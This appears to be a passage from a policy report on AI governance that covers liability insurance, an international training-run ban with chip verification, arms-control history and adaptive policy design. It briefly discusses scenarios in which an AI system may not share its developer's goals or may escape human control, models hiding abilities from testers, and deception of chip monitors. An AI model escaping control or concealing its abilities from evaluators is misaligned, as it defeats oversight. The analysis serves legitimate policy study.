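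After a crash, the same premium would equal 40 per cent of the company's remaining assets. The company would have to stop training dangerous models, find someone to rescue it, or ask the government to waive the insurance requirement. Stopping might be best for safety, but legislators trying to save jobs would be tempted to grant the waiver.

Insurers also have to set a price without a record of past catastrophes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes modelling the causes of accidents, as nuclear insurers do, and suggests that insurance may regulate catastrophic risk more effectively than today's public institutions. That seems optimistic for a rapid transformation. Nuclear reactors change slowly, but a one-year AI insurance policy might cover models that did not exist when the insurer priced it. Shorter policies would help, if insurers could assess the new models fast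 enough.

Many insurers are currently avoiding AI risk. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, as *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) explains. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no replacement cover from insurers in the regular state-regulated market. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think tank's report that most policies still don't mention AI, which leaves customers unsure whether they have cover.

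The exclusions are likely to cause disputes about what counts as an AI loss. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, notes that AI already drafts marketing materials and screens job applicants, so a broadly worded exclusion could affect ordinary claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

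Most of this concerns businesses that use AI, not the companies that train frontier models. It still matters to developers, because a victim who finds that a local business has no cover will look for someone richer to sue. Insurers are also withdrawing from small AI risks while the economy is growing, which is a poor sign for compulsory insurance.

### Would a nuclear-style pool survive a fiscal crisis?

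*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes covering AI catastrophes in layers, partly to guard against a sudden withdrawal of private insurance. The structure would be comparable to that of the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed to cover US nuclear accidents. As the paper describes the Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest.

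Sharing the second layer gives companies a reason to watch each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that frontier developers could all join a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each would have a say in how its rivals behaved. But a single AI crash could ruin every developer in the pool, whereas nuclear operators have fairly steady incomes from selling electricity.

In the table, if a $50 billion accident happens when three developers are left, each with $500 million, the insurers can still pay their full share.

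| Who pays | Normal conditions | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| AI industry | $13 billion | At most $1.5 billion |
| Government | $36.5 billion | At least $48 billion |

The US government could probably find $48 billion even in a depression, since that is less than 1 per cent of a year's federal spending. A smaller country, or one that nobody would lend to, might not be able to. Any government would struggle to pay for damage in the trillions, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* points out that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks.

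Victims would also have to rely on politicians, because under Price-Anderson Congress has to vote for any further money once the industry has paid its share. In a fiscal crisis, victims would be competing with banks, pensioners and the unemployed. A government could set money aside in advance by charging developers premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, although no American nuclear accident has been expensive enough to test the upper layers. A government short of cash could also spend the premiums on something else.

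Critics can reasonably object that a state guarantee encourages recklessness. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* replies that a government can't credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or leave disaster victims without help. It carries the risk anyway, so it may as well charge for it and set conditions. This is a good argument for premiums that rise with danger, but it is much weaker if the government charges everyone the same.

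### A rival two months behind

The AI Futures Project uses liability to show how scenario scrutiny can reveal that a policy doesn't address the main danger. In its story, set in 2027, an American company called OpenBrain uses an AI system, Agent-4, to make its research 50 times faster. OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 shares its goals, and DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using the system, but shutting it down would give up the company's lead.

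The group argues that a strict liability law would not change this decision, though it might have prevented some risky public releases earlier. One reason is that courts are slow. Garcia's case took about two years from filing to dismissal, twelve times as long as OpenBrain's lead. But delay alone does not settle the question, because liability is supposed to work through fear of a future judgment.

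A stronger reason is that even a severe judgment may cost less than losing the race. If OpenBrain had assets of $5 billion and thought it had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, it would expect to pay $1 billion in damages. In March 2026, OpenAI's monthly revenue was higher than that. Setting damages above $5 billion would not deter OpenBrain further, because it could not pay them. If Agent-4 escaped human control, there might also be no court left to award damages.

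The AI Futures Project accepts that liability looks much better to someone who worries mainly about misuse. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, the courts would still function, and the hospital could try to show that the developer's safeguards were careless. Liability could also cover ordinary harms while other rules covered dangerous internal use. A rapid transformation would probably bring many more ordinary harms, since people would use AI more widely. Liability could therefore become more useful in everyday life while doing almost nothing about the race.

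### When the courts belong to the government

A government that controlled its judges could have them dismiss claims against loyal developers and award ruinous damages against its critics. Punitive damages for near misses would be especially easy to abuse, because they depend on a guess about a catastrophe that never happened.

A government could give favoured developers immunity from lawsuits. A legislature can do this openly, even in a democracy. In 2005, the US Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes other people committed with their products. Developers that work for the state may also have a defence under existing law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over designs the government had approved in reasonable detail. A developer whose model the government had approved might argue for similar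 protection, so a law that combined licensing with liability should state that approval is no defence.

Bot Mutiny reports that the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in a private copyright case, arguing that training on copyrighted writing is lawful and essential to national security. The statement falls far short of immunity, since a judge can reject the argument, but it suggests how a government might defend a company it considered strategically important.

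On the other hand, private lawsuits need no regulator's consent. Garcia sued Character.AI before the senators began their investigation, and she didn't have to persuade an agency that her son's death was a priority. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents, which may reveal a danger even if the claimant loses. And thousands of potential claimants, many of them able to use state courts, are harder to control than one official in the Commerce Department. V-Dem's scores give this argument some support, since they show American courts weakening much less than Congress in 2025. Lawsuits would stop working once the government could intimidate judges and claimants throughout the country, but they might remain effective for some time after a captured regulator had stopped enforcing its rules.

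Compulsory insurance would remove part of that advantage. If developers could not operate without cover, officials could shut down a developer that criticized them by pressing insurers to cancel its policy. This would be easiest if there were only one insurer. American Nuclear Insurers has had a monopoly on third-party cover for nuclear plants, and a mutual insurer for the whole AI industry would be similarly vulnerable to pressure. Officials would find this harder if developers could choose foreign insurers or deposit their own money with a court instead of buying insurance.

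## International agreements

A licensing agency has no power over a developer in another country, and few victims could collect damages there. If one government restrained its AI companies and a rival did not, the restraint might only change who built the dangerous system. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to act together. They would need to control what happens on their own territory, make promises that others can check, have a reason to stay in the agreement when leaving looks attractive, and respond to cheating.

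How much governments have to check on each other under an agreement depends on what they promise. Two governments can promise to warn each other about accidents without inspecting anything. But if they promise to stop training more powerful models, each has to be fairly sure that the other has no secret project.

### A ban on the largest training runs

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett analyses a demanding agreement. Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold. They would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to those centres. They would also restrict research that could undermine the threshold, such as work on more efficient training or on training across scattered sites. People could keep using existing AI models.

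The ban applies to training because controlling a finished model is much harder. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because nobody knows how to prove that the last copy is gone. Training leaves copies on many chips, and the largest open models fit into about one terabyte.

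Governments can do some verification without entering a rival's buildings, by studying satellite images, electricity supplies and records of chip sales. Inside declared data centres, they could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and chips that report whether they are training a model or only running one. If governments did not trust those reports, they could demand to see everything the chips were computing. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be easy to check but very expensive, because nobody could use those chips.

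Research is harder to verify than hardware. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can currently do frontier AI research, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Tracking researchers would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves.

A government with no secret AI project may still refuse to let a rival into its classified military data centres. Nuclear inspections offer a partial solution. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but they would still not know what the chips were computing. The AI Futures Project found, when it wrote a story about its own plan, that much of the technology for checking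 this does not exist yet.

### What could make the ban impossible

Barnett lists 15 changes that could make such a ban harder or impossible, and judges how they affect one another. In the table, a "dangerous model" is one that could cause a catastrophe or help build a model that could. The first row combines two changes with the same effects.

| Change | Can governments reverse it? | What it could directly cause | What it would make worse |
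|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can't track existing chips, or can't track new ones | With difficulty | Dangerous model | Distributed training, algorithmic progress, failed research limits, refusal of verification, weak enforcement |
| Developers deceive the chip monitors | Yes | Dangerous model, refusal of verification | Distributed training |
| Distributed training improves | With difficulty | Dangerous model | Algorithmic progress, release of a dangerous model, refusal of verification |
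| Algorithms become more efficient | Almost impossible | Dangerous model | Distributed training |
| New methods need less training compute | Almost impossible | Dangerous model | Refusal of verification |
| Research limits fail | With difficulty | Distributed training, algorithmic progress, new methods | None listed |
| Someone develops a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Its release, release of an autonomous model | Failed research limits |
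| Someone releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | None listed | Failed research limits |
| Someone releases an autonomous model | Almost impossible | None listed | None listed |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | None listed | Dangerous model, its release, company influence |
| AI companies gain influence | Yes | None listed | Dependence on AI, refusal of verification |
| States refuse verification | Yes | Failed research limits, dangerous model | Untracked chips, deceived monitors |
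| Nobody enforces the ban | Yes | Failed research limits | Refusal of verification |
| Power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | With difficulty | Dangerous model | Untracked chips, refusal of verification, weak enforcement |

Eight of the changes can lead directly to a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to undo. Eight changes, mostly the same ones, can cause states to refuse verification or make a refusal more damaging. A government that refuses inspectors can later change its mind, but by then it may have lost track of too many chips. The inspectors would then need to search more places, which would give governments another reason to refuse.

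The table records one researcher's judgement and does not include estimates of how likely each change is. Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and so wants governments to act early.

Economic collapse and authoritarian consolidation are not on the list. A crash would probably do most of its damage by scattering second-hand chips. It could also help, because AI companies would have less money for lobbying and society might depend on them less.

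### The case against preparing for restraint

Barnett assumes that governments may one day conclude that advanced AI is too dangerous to develop further. If so, preserving their ability to stop makes sense even for people who see no reason to stop today. The argument depends on judging that a halt might turn out to be right and that the downsides of keeping the option open are small.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to stop the technology from spreading, because they think such limits would be hard to enforce and would probably concentrate power. One expert surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) saw concentrated power as the major risk and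 wanted policies to shape open AI development. Barnett's research restrictions could prevent much of that development.

Others fear a rival's AI more than their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that keeping American companies in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, an option to halt has little value because halting would give up the lead.

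The second judgement is also open to dispute, since a later government could abuse a chip registry. But people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary can still support smaller agreements. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that would settle for much less certainty, such as from liability or company reports.

### When the Soviet Union broke up

The American and Soviet presidents signed START I, a major arms treaty, on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, under agreed counting rules. Less than five months later, the Soviet Union broke up amid economic collapse. About 1,900 of its long-range warheads were in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 80 in Belarus, and none of these three countries had signed the treaty. Ukraine alone had more nuclear weapons on its soil than Britain, France and China combined,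 although Moscow kept control of the launch codes.

In May 1992, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made the four former Soviet republics parties to the START I treaty in place of the Soviet Union. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

Ukraine delayed carrying out its promise. In November 1993 its parliament voted to give up only part of the arsenal. Two months later, Ukraine made a new deal with Russia and the United States. Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations, the United States would provide at least $175 million towards dismantling the weapons, and both would give assurances about Ukraine's security. START I came into force in December 1994, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November.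 Kazakhstan had already sent back its warheads.

Much of the money came from the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two US senators who proposed it. In December 1991, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme paid for secure railway wagons and storage sites, and for cutting up missiles. Over about two decades, it helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. It usually received around $400 million a year, a small fraction of 1 per cent of American defence spending. The United States and its allies also funded civilian research for tens of thousands of former weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills.

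So a treaty can survive the economic and political collapse of a party. But the Soviet collapse affected only one side, and the other was rich enough to pay. An AI crash could hit the American and Chinese governments together, and neither might want to fund the other's inspectors. The Soviet weapons were also large, guarded and impossible to copy. A bankrupt country's AI chips would be similar enough to those weapons for foreign governments to buy them up or move them, but an unpaid engineer could copy its AI models onto a portable drive and take them home.

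Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia nonetheless seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government asked to give up its AI lead in return for promises would notice this, and might insist on benefits that a partner could not later withdraw.

### The end of New START

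New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It also let each side inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said that it would stay within the limits. For the treaty's last three years, the limits therefore depended on little more than each side's promise to observe them.

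New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had already used the only extension it allowed. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down President Putin's offer to keep the central limits temporarily. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Even if both sides kept to that deal, it ended in August.

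For the first time in decades, no treaty limits how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia can have. Older treaties still ban nuclear weapons in orbit and nuclear tests above ground, and restrict the spread of the weapons to other countries.

Trump wants a new nuclear deal that includes China. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Averre's *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026) points out that adding a third country also adds another set of aims. When the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits. One hopeful sign, noted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia,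 U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), was that President Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first.

An AI agreement would face a similar problem of unequal strength. China can use only about an eighth of the world's AI compute, so a freeze on the number of chips would keep it permanently behind. China would have more reason to accept an equal limit on the size of training runs, which would hold back the leader first. American negotiators would probably prefer the freeze because it would preserve their country's lead.

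### When do governments walk away?

States rarely leave international commitments. Laurence Helfer, a legal scholar, counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, and most of these agreements had many members. *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. Governments were more likely to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members, or when other important members had left, and nationalism was not the main cause.

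A change of government can lead a state to break an international agreement. In a 2009 study of military alliances, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that states were more likely to break an alliance after their leader was replaced by one who drew support from different groups in society. The effect was weaker in democracies, where more people and institutions have a say in foreign policy.

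The recent American record is less reassuring. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under President Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under President Biden and left again under Trump. In 2018 Trump also abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. The Senate had never approved either agreement as a treaty, which made them easier to leave. But in 2019 Trump also withdrew from a Senate-approved treaty on medium-range missiles, after accusing Russia of violating it.

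None of these exits required a dictatorship or a depression. An AI agreement should therefore be able to survive ordinary elections, which in the United States give a new president the chance to withdraw at least once every four years. The general studies may understate the risk of withdrawal, because most international bodies demand far less of their members than a ban on building the most powerful technology of the day would. But a new president would have a stronger reason to stay in an AI agreement than in the climate agreement if leaving would lead rivals to immediately resume a dangerous race.

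### Authoritarian parties

An authoritarian government can sign an agreement quickly. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. China's leader faces no comparable obstacle. If the United States also became authoritarian, the two leaders might quickly conclude agreements that would otherwise take years.

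The leaders could also abandon the agreement quickly. Opponents in a legislature make an agreement harder to reach, but they may later defend it against a leader who wants to withdraw. The alliance study supports this, though Congress has weakened, which makes this protection less dependable in the United States.

Detecting violations is much harder in a closed society. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then ran a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat with tens of thousands of staff. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Apparently, nobody who knew this much had found a safe way to tell them in the previous 17 years. An AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers would place a heavier burden on open societies,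 because their violations would be more likely to leak.

Inspectors with firm rights of access can partly make up for the lack of a free press. A government that jails journalists may still admit foreign inspectors to agreed sites, as the Soviet Union did under its nuclear treaties. It will be less willing to let them search anywhere or interview researchers alone. An agreement would therefore be safer if it relied mainly on counting chips and measuring electricity rather than on testimony.

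If both sides became authoritarian, the agreement might survive because it served their leaders. They could use the chip records to watch critics at home, and keep the limits on independent developers while quietly exempting their own security services. At the Shenzhen meeting, the three leaders made no progress on arms limits but agreed on criticism of the International Criminal Court. Similar governments could plausibly agree on the parts of an AI treaty that protected them from outsiders.

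### When winning takes only months

In a rapid transformation, a country could cheat on an agreement and gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed. Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The Iran deal was meant to lengthen this from two or three months to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to respond. If a secret AI project needs two years to gain a decisive lead and inspectors usually find such projects within six months, cheating will usually fail. If AI speeds up research so much that the project needs only four months, the same inspectors will usually be too late.

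Notice periods cause a similar problem. New START allowed a party to leave with three months' notice. Such short notice mattered little when a new missile took years to build, but at the recent rate of progress, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double in three months.

But rapid progress could also frighten governments into cooperating. Suppose a government values winning the race at 300 points and would lose 100 if inspectors caught it cheating before it won. If w is its chance of winning before it is caught, it can expect to gain by cheating when 300w is greater than 100(1 − w), or when w is more than 25 per cent. If winning also carries a risk, x, of losing control of the system, in which case the winner loses 1,000 points, the value of winning falls to 300(1 − x) − 1,000x and the government has less incentive to cheat.

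| Believed risk of losing control | Value of winning | Chance of success needed before cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 25% |
| 5% | 235 | 30% |
| 20% | 40 | 71% |
| 30% | −90 | Cheating never pays |

The figures are invented, but others would show a similar pattern. Mild concern hardly changes the incentive to cheat, but serious alarm can remove it entirely if both governments share it. If one believed the risk was 30 per cent and the other 5 per cent, the first would have to fear that the second was cheating. It might then start its own project because it would rather take the risk itself than leave the decision to a reckless rival.

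Shared alarm has led rivals to reach agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, then set up a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. For AI, the alarming event might have to be an accident bad enough to persuade both governments but mild enough to leave time for talks, and planners can't count on one happening.

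### War and the threat of sabotage

A war between the United States and China would probably end any agreement that depended on inspections. Barnett argues that a prolonged conflict could prevent all coordination on AI and increase the pressure to build more powerful systems, even if leaders on both sides thought AI was an existential threat.

Arms control talks can stop long before a war. According to the Arms Control Association, China ended its nuclear discussions with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The promise to respect New START's limits remained in place after both the inspections and the talks had stopped. An AI ban might fare worse, because satellite images can still show how many missile silos a country has after inspections end, but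 not what a data centre is computing.

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a signed agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate other states, the others would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Because states would expect this response, none would try to build such a system.

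Deterrence through sabotage has advantages when politics is unstable. It requires no Senate vote and no trust, and a new president can't withdraw from it by signing a letter. Even an impoverished state could afford hackers, and the threat of sabotage might deter an authoritarian government that would never admit inspectors.

But the threat works only if rivals can see the project, damage it badly enough to matter, and act before it succeeds. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Copies of a model or a better algorithm would be harder to destroy than centrifuges, and a developer could also spread its training across many sites. In a rapid transformation, a rival might have only weeks to decide whether a new model was ordinary or the start of a bid for dominance,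 and a mistaken attack could start a war.

Relying on sabotage leaves less room for error than nuclear deterrence because a state has to strike first, on intelligence that may be poor, rather than wait until it is attacked. An agreement on which AI systems each side may train would reduce this danger by clarifying what counts as a violation. Barnett's regime would also need some threat of punishment, including military force in extreme cases, so the two approaches overlap.

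### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have started talking about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Bessent also hoped to exchange standards for testing models.

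A warning channel is useful because neither side has to admit inspectors or give up an advantage to use it. It could therefore survive a change of government and perhaps a period of hostility. But it still needs staff, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would run the channel or what would follow an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how advanced its models were.

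AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This seems to go further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the new agreement mainly in terms of "major" military actions. It would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors can't watch a general make a decision, and an officer who approves every recommendation from a computer would technically satisfy the rule. The US government tightened its controls on China's access to chips the same week, but Bessent said the competition would not affect the military agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

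Experts were already doubtful about ambitious agreements before these talks began. In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives in two rounds. In the first, 86 per cent considered it desirable to have robust global AI governance, through treaties or international bodies, by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. Another 37 per cent thought it unlikely, and the rest were neutral. About half wanted governments to severely restrict larger models for safety reasons in the next few years, but only 9 per cent expected it.

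The researchers invited 203 people and only 22 answered the first round, so the percentages are rough. The experts also could not have known how fast AI would advance over the next two years. Their ratings of the forums are still informative. They rated cooperation on technical standards and agreements through bodies such as the OECD highest, and the United Nations considerably lower because they doubted it could act fast enough. Standards bodies can't stop a country from training a dangerous model, but they could settle how to test one. American and Chinese officials would need to agree on the tests before either could trust the other's results.

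## Policies designed to change as the future unfolds

A compute threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may miss most of them in three years, and an international agreement has to outlast the governments that sign it. No legislature can write a fixed rule that suits all the conditions it might face, but it can decide in advance how a rule will change, who will change it, and what evidence will trigger the change.

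### Tipping points and pathways

Dutch water planners needed a method like this after 2006, when new national climate scenarios put regulations and strategic plans out of date. The government wanted plans that depended less on any particular forecast. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) describes the resulting method. Planners first identify the conditions under which a measure will stop meeting its goal, then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. A dike that can cope with a sea level rise of one metre can still do so if a new climate model moves the expected date of that rise from 2100 to 2080.

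A measure reaches what Haasnoot and colleagues call an adaptation tipping point when it stops meeting its goal. Planners find the tipping point of each available measure, then map the possible sequences of measures. The result resembles a metro map, where each measure is a line running forward through time and each tipping point is a station where planners have to change lines.

The method's standard illustration is an imaginary river, the Waas, which is too shallow for ships on 29 days in an average year. The planners want to reduce this to seven, and they test four measures in 30 simulated futures. Switching to medium-sized ships fails almost at once. Small-scale dredging works until at least 2077, while large-scale dredging and small ships both work beyond 2100. The planners still choose small-scale dredging, because it is cheap and leaves the other options open. Buying small ships now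 would be expensive and might prove unnecessary. The planners also monitor the river's flow and look for places to put the dredged soil, so that they can switch later.

A signpost for switching has to be timely, leaving enough time to prepare and implement the next measure before the tipping point. It also has to be reliable, neither missing real changes nor raising false alarms. Severe floods make a poor signpost because they are so rare that a trend in them might take decades to show, even though officials naturally want to monitor what they are trying to prevent. A government that waited for AI catastrophes to become more frequent would have the same problem and much less time to act.

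Triggers can also be graded, so that larger changes prompt stronger responses. In *Dynamic Adaptive Planning*, Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel (2019) give the example of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which would be in trouble if its main airline, KLM, left. If 25 per cent of KLM's flights move elsewhere, the airport seeks other airlines. At 50 per cent, it alters its terminal to serve passengers who start or end their journeys in Amsterdam. At 80 per cent, the planners reconsider the whole plan. Walker and colleagues concede that long-term monitoring can be expensive and that politicians may resist committing themselves in advance.

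### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has used this approach nationally for more than a decade. Its Delta Programme plans flood defences and freshwater supplies up to a century ahead. Bloemen and colleagues (2019), in *DMDU into Practice*, recall that officials knew well before the disastrous flood of 1953 that a storm could breach the dikes, but kept prioritising other things. To try to prevent a repeat, the founders gave the programme a separate fund and a commissioner who serves for seven years at some distance from daily politics, an arrangement Bloemen and colleagues compare to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast.

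An official evaluation in 2016 credited the law behind the programme with remarkable results during a period of economic setbacks and political instability. This is encouraging for anyone designing an AI agency to survive a slump, but the setbacks were far milder than a depression, and almost nobody in Dutch politics opposes flood defences. Several of the chapter's authors helped design the programme's approach.

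Some of the programme's spending keeps options open. Near Nijmegen, for example, the government built a river bypass that the current climate did not require, because houses would otherwise have covered the land before the bypass was needed.

According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, the commissioner reports every year and reassesses the main decisions every six years. A Signal Group, with members from the meteorological institute, the statistics office and several research bodies, looks for developments that might require a change of plan. Its remit includes economic conditions, technology and political preferences as well as the physical environment (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024). When the group warned that the sea might be rising faster, the minister's first response was a research programme, started in 2019, that cost little compared with construction. Researchers then examined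 how well the current approach would hold up if the sea rose by between 0.5 and 5 metres (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026).

The second six-yearly review came out in September 2026 and concluded that carrying on as before "is not an option". DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the commissioner wants spending to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP to at least 2 per cent, an extra €11 billion or more a year. The commissioner also wants preparations to start now for replacing the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, and expects some farmers to have to change their crops. The review served its purpose by publicly identifying the plan as inadequate, but it can only make recommendations, and the government still has to find the money.

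AI policy could copy the Delta Program's fund, commissioner and Signal Group more easily than its timetable. The program's second review began in mid-2023, according to HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, so it took about three years. If the recent rate continued, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double 12 times during a review that long.

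### A pathway for a compute threshold

Suppose a reporting law is meant to tell an agency about every model with a certain dangerous ability before anyone uses it. The law covers every training run above 10²⁵ operations, and training such a model currently takes 10²⁶. The threshold reaches its tipping point when researchers can produce the ability with only 10²⁵ operations.

The date depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, and the next measure takes L years to bring in. For the measure to be ready when the compute needed reaches the threshold T, work on it has to start while the compute needed is still T × rᴸ. The table uses the estimates of r that Barnett reports, which range from 3 to 60.

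| Yearly fall | Threshold fails after | Trigger if an agency can act in six months | Trigger if a new statute takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷, already passed |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁸, already passed |

An agency that can act in six months gets some warning in every row. A legislature that needs two years must start within about a month in the first row and is already too late in the other two.

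When the trigger arrives, the agency could lower the threshold to 10²⁴, which would work for another 25, 12 or 7 months. By then, according to Rahman's model, the law would apply to anyone with about $1.6 million of hardware, and the agency might receive more reports than it could read, which would be a second tipping point. The agency could then require a report on any model that passed a test for the dangerous ability, whatever its size. This would work until there were too many developers to check or models could hide the ability from testers. The agency could instead cover every company that spent more than a set amount on AI research, which would work for large firms but miss small ones. Beyond the last tipping point, no reporting rule would meet the goal, and the government would have to protect the likely targets instead, for example by repairing software or stockpiling vaccines.

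The agency can switch to one of these options only if it already has a working test and the original statute allows duties based on abilities or companies as well as on compute.

The agency also needs a signpost, since it can't directly observe how much compute the ability requires. It could test models of many sizes and record the smallest one that has the ability. A secret project might already have got the ability from a smaller one, so the agency should treat the recorded size as an upper limit and set its trigger early.

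### Four legal tools

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 when Congress could not agree on a renewal. An expiry date forces a decision, but legislators may renew a power out of habit or let a useful one lapse through deadlock. Sunset clauses suit a power to block models better than a duty to report them, because losing the reports would leave the government without its signposts.

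A scheduled review requires someone to examine a law by a certain date. It is less risky than a sunset clause because the law stays in force, but that also means a government can ignore the findings. A legislature could make them harder to ignore by requiring a vote on the review's recommendations.

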